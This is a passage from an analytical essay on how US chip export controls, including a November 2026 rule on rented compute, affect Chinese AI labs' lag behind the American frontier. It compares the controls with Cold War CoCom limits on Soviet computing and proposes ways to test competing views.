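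Moonshot now expects the shortage to affect its release schedule. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI's delayed model, with about 3 trillion parameters, could slip into 2027 for the same reason. In the meantime, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a much larger model.

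Releasing models openly eases part of the shortage, because other companies supply the chips to run them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chips that American companies use to serve Chinese models don't count toward China's total under any of the proposed caps, except perhaps under the broadest reading of the SCALE Act.

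### What would have happened without controls

The lag shrank between 2024 and mid-2026 while Washington tightened its rules, but this doesn't show that the rules failed, because the lag might have shrunk faster without them. If the rules halved China's compute, then by the formula used earlier they lengthened its lag by about 2.4 months if algorithms spread at once, and by about 5 months if they didn't. Without the rules, K3 might have arrived two to three months behind the American frontier in the first case, or level with it in the second.

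The record also cannot show that the controls worked. RAND argues that they substantially slowed China even though officials often took months to act on warnings, but nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Chan names limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories, especially startups, so some of the compute gap would exist even if Nvidia could sell China any chip. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, about 50 percent more than Alibaba planned to spend over three years.

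The Soviet case shows why export controls shouldn't be credited with a technology gap just because both existed. From 1949, Western governments used a committee called CoCom to limit exports to the Soviet bloc, and these limits later covered computers. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the bloc began producing its own copies in the early 1970s. By the 1980s, according to the political scientist Joseph Nye, the Soviet Union had about 50,000 personal computers and the United States had 30 million.

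Historians and official studies mostly blame the Soviet system for the Soviet lag in computing. Seymour Goodman, who led a 1988 National Research Council study of export controls on computers, emphasized the planned economy, in which factories had output targets and little reason to offer customers service or good software. The sociologists Manuel Castells and Emma Kiselyova add military secrecy and the decision to copy IBM, so new Soviet machines used designs that were years old. The CoCom embargo made parts and equipment harder to get, but it was not the main cause. Chinese AI companies have fewer of these handicaps because they compete hard for customers and publish much of their research. Chip controls could therefore account for a larger share of China's gap than CoCom did of the Soviet gap, even though China's gap is much smaller.

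### Why November 2026 is a better test

The effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips should be easier to measure than that of earlier controls, because the rule has a definite date, applies to more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, and affects some laboratories much more than others. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, the formula implies that their lag would grow by 1.6 to 3.3 months, to a total of roughly six to nine months starting from K3's position. Two indexes can differ by more than that increase for the same model, so a fair test has to use one index throughout and average several models.

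American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats these defenses and the loss of rented chips as a joint threat. Comparing laboratories can separate their effects. Losing rented chips should hurt companies that depend on renting, while better defenses should also hurt those that own plenty of chips.

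The table shows what we should expect on Epoch's index by the end of 2027 under each position, if rented compute falls.

| Position | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Total compute decides, and Washington can limit it (Moolenaar, McGuire) | The lag settles at seven months or more, and laboratories that rented their chips slow down most |
| Concentration matters more than the total (Harithas) | One well-supplied Chinese laboratory stays within about five months while most others fall far behind |
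| China can replace American chips (Huang) | The lag stays near five months, and Chinese laboratories train their best models on Huawei chips |
| Better algorithms make up for missing chips (Chan) | The lag stays near five months without larger training runs |
| Distillation kept China close | The lag grows about equally at laboratories with many chips and with few |

Moonshot's next major model will be an early sign. If Moonshot keeps its usual pace, the model would arrive around January 2027. On the company's own pessimistic forecast, it would arrive in July or later. An unchanged lag would count against the first position only if Chinese companies had lost their rented chips. If they had found new suppliers, that would show that Washington can't hold down China's total compute, but it wouldn't show whether the total matters. A deliberate American slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would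 also shorten the lag, no matter how well the controls were working.
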